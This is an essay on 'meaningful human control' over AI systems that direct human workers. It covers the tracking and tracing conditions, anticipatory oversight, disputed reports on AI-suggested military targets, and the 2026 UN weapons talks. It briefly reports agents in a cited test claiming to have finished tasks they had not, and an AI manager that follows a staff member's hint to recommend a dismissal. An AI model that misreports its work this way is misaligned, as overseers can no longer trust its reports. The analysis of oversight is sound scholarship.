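The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it was central to UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. The word "meaningful" matters because a soldier who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on controls the weapon only in a trivial sense. The phrase still has no universally accepted definition,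 and the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

The debate about meaningful human control began with weapons that might act without a person. An AI system that directs human operators always has a person to carry out its decisions, but that does not mean anyone controls them.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions that any system under meaningful human control must meet. They adapted a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, state the two conditions roughly as follows:

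- **Tracking:** the whole system of humans and AI responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs the system or interacts with it has a proper moral and technical understanding of its behaviour, its capabilities and its possible effects.

They explain tracking with a thermometer. The mercury tracks temperature because its height changes with the temperature and stays the same if only the humidity changes. Similarly, someone who accepts a new job only when the salary is higher is tracking money, even if they say they love the work.

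Suppose a directing system tells a painter to paint a bedroom today, and a baby sleeps there. If the painting would go ahead whether or not a baby slept there, the arrangement doesn't track the baby's safety as a reason to postpone the job. The software doesn't have to do all the tracking. If it has no information about the baby but the painter sees the cot and postpones the job, the human and the software together have responded to the right reason.

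Tracing requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. An engineer may know how the software chooses rooms without realising that it could send painters into rooms where people sleep. The landlord may know who sleeps where but not how the software chooses. Neither can properly answer for the instruction, even though together they have all the relevant knowledge.

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons the system should track. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that they must be reasons that count in favour of an action, not merely ones that motivate the person in charge. If a landlord wants to lock out a tenant illegally, a system that immediately sends someone to change the locks responds perfectly to the landlord's wishes, but on Veluwenkamp's view it is still not under meaningful human control.

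### Nearer and more distant reasons

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish reasons by how close they are to an action. A proximal reason concerns what to do now, such as a driver's intention to brake. A distal reason is a broader plan, value or policy, such as the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes their example of a self-driving car that slows, merges and gives way whenever it should, but does not follow the driver's plan for the whole journey.

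With a directing system, the nearer reasons often belong to the operator and the more distant ones to the deployer. Suppose a warehouse has a policy of sharing heavy lifting fairly. When a picker reports a wet floor, the system immediately sends them down another aisle, but over the week it gives the same picker most of the heavy boxes. It has responded to the nearer reason but not to the more distant one. Another system might share the boxes fairly but have no way to receive the information that the picker hurt their wrist that morning.

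### Four design properties

The two conditions don't tell an engineer what to build, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties that designers can work towards. They illustrate them with automated cars and automated job interviews, but the properties also apply to systems that instruct people:

1. **An explicit moral operating domain.** Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which automated driving should work. The proposal adds moral limits, since a person can use a hammer as a weapon but ought not to. A property company could specify that its system may schedule repairs but may not send anyone into an occupied flat without the tenant's consent.
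2. **Compatible representations.** The people and the AI need pictures of the task, and of each other, that fit together. If the system lists a room as empty and the painter can see a cot, their pictures conflict and someone needs to correct the system's.
3. **Responsibility that matches ability and authority.** If a painter can't postpone a job, the company shouldn't hold them responsible for its timing.
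4. **Explicit links to people who know they are responsible.** For each instruction, it should be possible to find a person who answers for it and was aware of this beforehand.

The third property is especially demanding for deployers because operators need the information, time and permission to act differently, not just more responsibility on paper.

### Why a human hand is not enough

Suppose an AI system in a care home tells a care assistant which numbered capsule to give each resident. The assistant doesn't know what the capsules contain. One resident has developed an allergy to the medicine in capsule 12, but the assistant hands it over as instructed.

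The assistant's involvement doesn't help with tracking. If the software has no record of the resident's allergy, the assistant still gives them capsule 12. The assistant's involvement doesn't help with tracing either, because the assistant understands neither the medicine nor the software. Replacing the assistant with a conveyor belt would not change how well the arrangement meets either condition.

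A system can also be under meaningful human control without a person carrying out the action. A gas heater that shuts itself off when it detects carbon monoxide responds to a very good reason, and the engineer who designed it may understand it well enough to be held accountable for it.

The assistant would contribute to control if the label named the medicine, the resident's allergies were on a chart, and the assistant was allowed to withhold a capsule and call a nurse. A pharmacist who understood both the medicines and the software could meet the tracing condition. These changes would give people the knowledge and authority to affect the result, which handing over a capsule doesn't provide.

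### The dismissal at Andon Market

The dismissal at Andon Market meets the tracing condition fairly well. Luna recommended it after a leading question, and people at the lab then carried it out. The people who reviewed it knew what losing a job means, had the authority to stop it, and could read Luna's logs. They probably couldn't explain exactly why the model changed its recommendation, but they knew enough about the case to answer for the decision.

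Tracking is more doubtful. When Luna excused each late arrival, it responded to nearer reasons, such as the first hour usually being quiet, and not to the more distant reasons in its own attendance policy. Each excuse was defensible, but together they produced a pattern that the policy was supposed to prevent.

When Luna finally recommended dismissal, it may have been responding to the employee's lateness or to the staff member's hint. The lab could have investigated this by replaying the conversation without the hint, and again with the hint but with an employee who was rarely late. If Luna didn't recommend dismissal in the first test but did in the second, it was contributing little judgment. In that case, the dismissal could still have been under human control, but by the staff member who gave the hint.

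### A squad with an AI commander

Sparrow and Henschke's minotaur, a team in which an AI system commands human soldiers, is harder to assess. Suppose an officer sends an AI-directed squad to clear a street and forbids it to fire on the clinic there. The clinic moved yesterday, but the AI's map still shows it at the old location. The system orders a soldier to fire at a building where the soldier can see patients.

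The system follows the officer's rule as its map represents it, but defeats the rule's purpose. The squad as a whole still tracks the right reason if the soldier can report the patients and the system then withdraws the order, but not if the system keeps the order in place despite the report and the soldier obeys. The soldier could also refuse, but a soldier who may be punished for refusing has much less authority over the shot than pulling the trigger suggests.

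Tracing would require the officer to know that the map can be a day out of date and to understand what this could mean for the people in the street. An officer who knows only that the system did well in exercises couldn't properly answer for the order.

A human sergeant might have the same old map, so the problem isn't unique to machines. But Baum and colleagues point out that someone who delegates to another person can check that person's understanding in conversation. A sergeant learns over years of service why armies spare clinics, and an officer can ask whether the sergeant understands why it matters. An AI system may answer that question well, but the conversation won't necessarily change how it behaves.

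### An analyst with 20 seconds

Armies already use software that suggests targets for people to approve. The best-known account of such approvals, which is disputed, is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report in +972 Magazine. Citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, he reported that a system called Lavender had marked Palestinians as suspected militants for possible bombing. According to his sources, officers early in the war in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

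The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that, according to the military, analysts use AI to help identify targets but examine them independently with senior officers. One intelligence officer told the news agency that he had caught an error where the only evidence against a group of people was a spreadsheet called "finals", which listed students taking exams.

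If Abraham's sources were right, the approvals tracked little besides whether the target was a man. An officer who checked only this would have approved a militant and a male teacher alike. The approval would also have contributed little to tracing, because 20 seconds isn't enough to understand why the system chose a particular person. If the military's description is right, analysts could have changed the outcome for reasons that matter, as the officer who opened the spreadsheet did. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without records of how long the approvals took and what evidence the analysts opened.

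The time available limits what even a conscientious analyst can do, so a commander who demands a certain number of names an hour also decides how much control the analyst will have. At 20 seconds each, an analyst could approve 180 names in an hour, and if 10% were wrong, 18 would be mistakes. With ten minutes for each name, the analyst could check only six an hour, but might have time to notice that the evidence was an exam list.

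The software's suggestions are formally only advice, but they may be closer to instructions in practice if the analyst has to justify every rejection but no approvals, or if superiors complain when the list is too short.

### Whether refusing is a form of control

Some people would say that operators in these cases have a form of control as long as they can refuse. Tracking is a condition on the whole system, which includes the operators, so a painter who refuses to paint a baby's bedroom makes the whole system respond to a reason that the software missed. A directing system also can't do anything physical unless someone is willing to carry out its instructions. The café staff in Stockholm had no say in what Mona ordered, but they did not put the eggs in the high-speed oven.

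An operator can have this kind of control without understanding the whole plan. A train passenger who pulls the emergency brake controls whether the train hits someone on the track, even if the passenger knows nothing about the timetable.

The opposing view is that the power to refuse is often control in name only. Operators can refuse only for reasons they can see. In the office building where four permitted repairs disabled all the fire protection, none of the contractors had a reason to refuse their own job. Refusing also doesn't let an operator choose a better plan, and the system may send the instruction to someone else. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) similarly distinguishes a review that records a rejection but leaves the action possible from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what can happen next.

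Calling a weak power "control" can also make it easier to blame the person who has it. Baum and colleagues cite research by Faas and others on how involving a person can lend legitimacy to decisions that person didn't substantively control. An analyst who approves 180 names an hour might make a bombing campaign look more carefully supervised than it is.

Refusing an instruction can give an operator real control over a single step, but only if the operator can recognise the harm and refuse without serious penalty, and the refusal stops the step. Many deployers could meet these requirements for dangers that are visible on site. Even then, someone else has to control the plan as a whole, because its dangers may not be visible from any one step.

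### Control over goals and plans

A third view is that control belongs mainly at the level of goals and plans, and so doesn't have to run through the operator. Baum and colleagues provide the most developed argument for this kind of control, although they write about AI agents in general rather than agents that instruct people. They call it anticipatory oversight, and contrast it with reactive oversight, in which a person monitors a system's actions and intervenes. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

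1. Reactive oversight of an agent has structural limits. Checking every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing overall patterns is too coarse to prevent harms that become visible only afterwards.
2. People must therefore also exercise oversight before the agent acts. The principal, meaning the person who delegates work to the agent, does this by setting a "normative agenda" for it.
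3. The agenda puts the principal's more distant reasons into a form that the agent's behaviour can track and the principal can later inspect and revise.
4. People have a duty to guard against the harms that their role makes them responsible for preventing. For someone who delegates to an agent, setting and maintaining the agenda is how they fulfil that duty.
5. Because the principal had the opportunity to take precautions, they must answer for harm within the scope of their role, even if they were not at fault.

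An agenda consists of the purposes of the work, the limits on what the agent may do, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision to a person. After each period of work, the principal compares the agent's actions with the agenda, revises the agenda, and lets the agent continue.

In the paper's main example, a research-group leader uses an AI agent to manage her correspondence. The agent declines meetings one at a time, each for a good reason, such as a slot already taken. Over a week, most of the meetings it declines are with students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares a lot about supervising students and would never have approved this pattern, but she couldn't have seen it in any single refusal. When she inspects the week's work, she realises she must add supervision to the agenda.

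The fifth step depends on the difference between answering for something and deserving blame for it. If the agent exposes a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen, the leader owes the injured colleague an account of what she did to prevent it. If she can justify her agenda or excuse a gap in it, she deserves no blame. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for a harm if they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Maximilian Kiener, who co-wrote the paper, replies that taking precautions is a way to respond to those reasons.

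This would narrow the responsibility gap, because somebody would always owe an explanation for harm within the scope of their role. It wouldn't settle who must pay compensation. If the agent failed to follow a reasonable agenda, the developer may also have to answer for the harm, and both would then be fully answerable instead of each taking a share.

The argument fits many directing systems well. The property company could have stated in its agenda that no two fire protection measures may be out of use at once. That rule would have prevented the danger that no individual contractor could see, and the company would have had to explain leaving it out.

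But Baum and colleagues say that anticipatory oversight complements reactive oversight rather than replacing it. An agenda can't list every nearer reason, such as a cot in a bedroom, and operators are often the only people who can see these reasons. A good agenda for a directing system would therefore include an operator's objection among the conditions for handing a decision to a person. The deployer can control the plan but still needs operators who can interrupt it.

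The theory is also limited to a single human principal, which leaves out most companies and armies. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to extend it to institutions or to several people who share oversight. Inspection can also fail, as in a test they cite where some live agents reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished. Deployers should therefore sometimes check a directing system's reports with the people on site, for example by asking the person in a room whether it is as safe as the system reported.

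A deployer could also write an impressive agenda and never use it. Baum and colleagues accept that documents and inspection schedules can create an illusion of control. They argue that people should postpone using high-risk agents if current technology can't make an agenda clear, inspectable and easy to revise. The standard is demanding, and a company that wanted to save money on maintenance would have a strong incentive to claim it had met it.

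### How to measure control

If control can be an illusion, deployers need a way to test whether it is real. Researchers have made more progress on this with cars than with workplaces. Some have judged control indirectly by analysing crashes or interviewing users, and others have combined questionnaires with measurements of how people interact with firefighting robots. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) combined questionnaires with behavioural measurements in a driving simulator.

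The study's 24 participants drove along a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower traffic. In each automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcycle without warning and would have hit it if the driver hadn't intervened. The study compared two ways of dividing control. In shared control, the driver and the automation pushed on the steering wheel at the same time. In traded control, the automation steered until the driver turned the wheel with enough force, then handed over control completely.

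After each automated trial, participants rated statements about three of the four design properties from 1 to 10, for example whether the driver had sufficient control, felt that the car understood their intentions, and felt responsible. The researchers left out the fourth, the moral operating domain, because it was the same for both kinds of control. They also measured reaction times, steering forces, how close the car came to the motorcycle, and other aspects of the driving.

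Drivers reacted faster with shared control and kept a larger safety margin. But their behavior poorly predicted how much control they felt they had. The data confirmed only one of 15 predicted links between the measurements and the ratings: drivers felt less understood when they and the automation pushed the wheel in opposite directions. One other link was significant but ran opposite to the prediction, as drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure tended to feel more in control.

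Some drivers also felt that the car anticipated them, although it followed a prerecorded path and never adapted to their intentions. A friendly directing system could easily create the same impression, so a deployer shouldn't rely on a survey in which operators report feeling in control. George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary evidence for the method, because the sample was small and came from one university's community.

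Nobody seems to have used this method to study people who take instructions from a system. The table lists possible measures for such a study, with one row for each design property.

| Property | What to ask the operator | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operating domain | Were any of today's instructions off limits? | How often the system gives test instructions that break the deployer's rules |
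| Compatible representations | What is this task for, and whom could it affect? | How closely the answer matches the plan and the actual site |
| Ability and authority | Could you have stopped this task? | How often an objection stops the task for everyone, and how quickly |
| A responsible person | Who answers for this instruction? | Whether that person knows it, and can explain the instruction |

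A deployer could also test tracking directly by creating pairs of simulated tasks that differ in one important fact, such as whether a baby is sleeping in the room. Suppose the system gives the right instruction for both tasks in 70 of 100 pairs. In the other 30, it tells the painters to paint despite the baby, but in 12 of those they notice the baby and postpone the job. The system and the painters together then track the baby's safety in 82 pairs. If the painters had followed every instruction, the total would have stayed at 70, and the deployer couldn't have claimed that their presence added any control.

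The test should also include pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the colour of the door, which shouldn't affect whether the system postpones the job. Even a good result would cover only the reasons somebody thought to test, and it wouldn't measure tracing. To measure that, an outsider would have to question the person who supposedly understands the system, perhaps by asking them to predict what it will do in an unfamiliar case.

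### The UN talks after November 2026

The talks that made the phrase "meaningful human control" famous have still not produced binding rules. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Countries gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

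The mandate uses the word "develop" as a compromise because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons countries can prohibit under international humanitarian law and which they can only regulate.

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding treaty. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. In September the parties had agreed on a non-binding text that could lead to international rules, according to The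 News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). In October, 163 states had supported negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, which doesn't need consensus.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that it fell short of the UN Secretary-General's goal of a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The International Committee of the Red Cross also regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It wants countries to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the others.

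NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) points out that the agreement creates no new restrictions for now. Existing humanitarian law continues to apply, but how much human judgment should remain when a system identifies and attacks a target is still unresolved.

These talks concern weapons that select or attack targets with limited human intervention, so they do not easily cover the analyst with 20 seconds or the squad with an AI commander, where a person approves the target or pulls the trigger. If the experts define human control as the presence of a person at the last step, an army could comply even if that person had no time to think. A definition based on what the person understands and can change might also cover software that recommends targets. Either definition would need the consent of all 128 parties, including those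 that refused to accept the word "negotiate".
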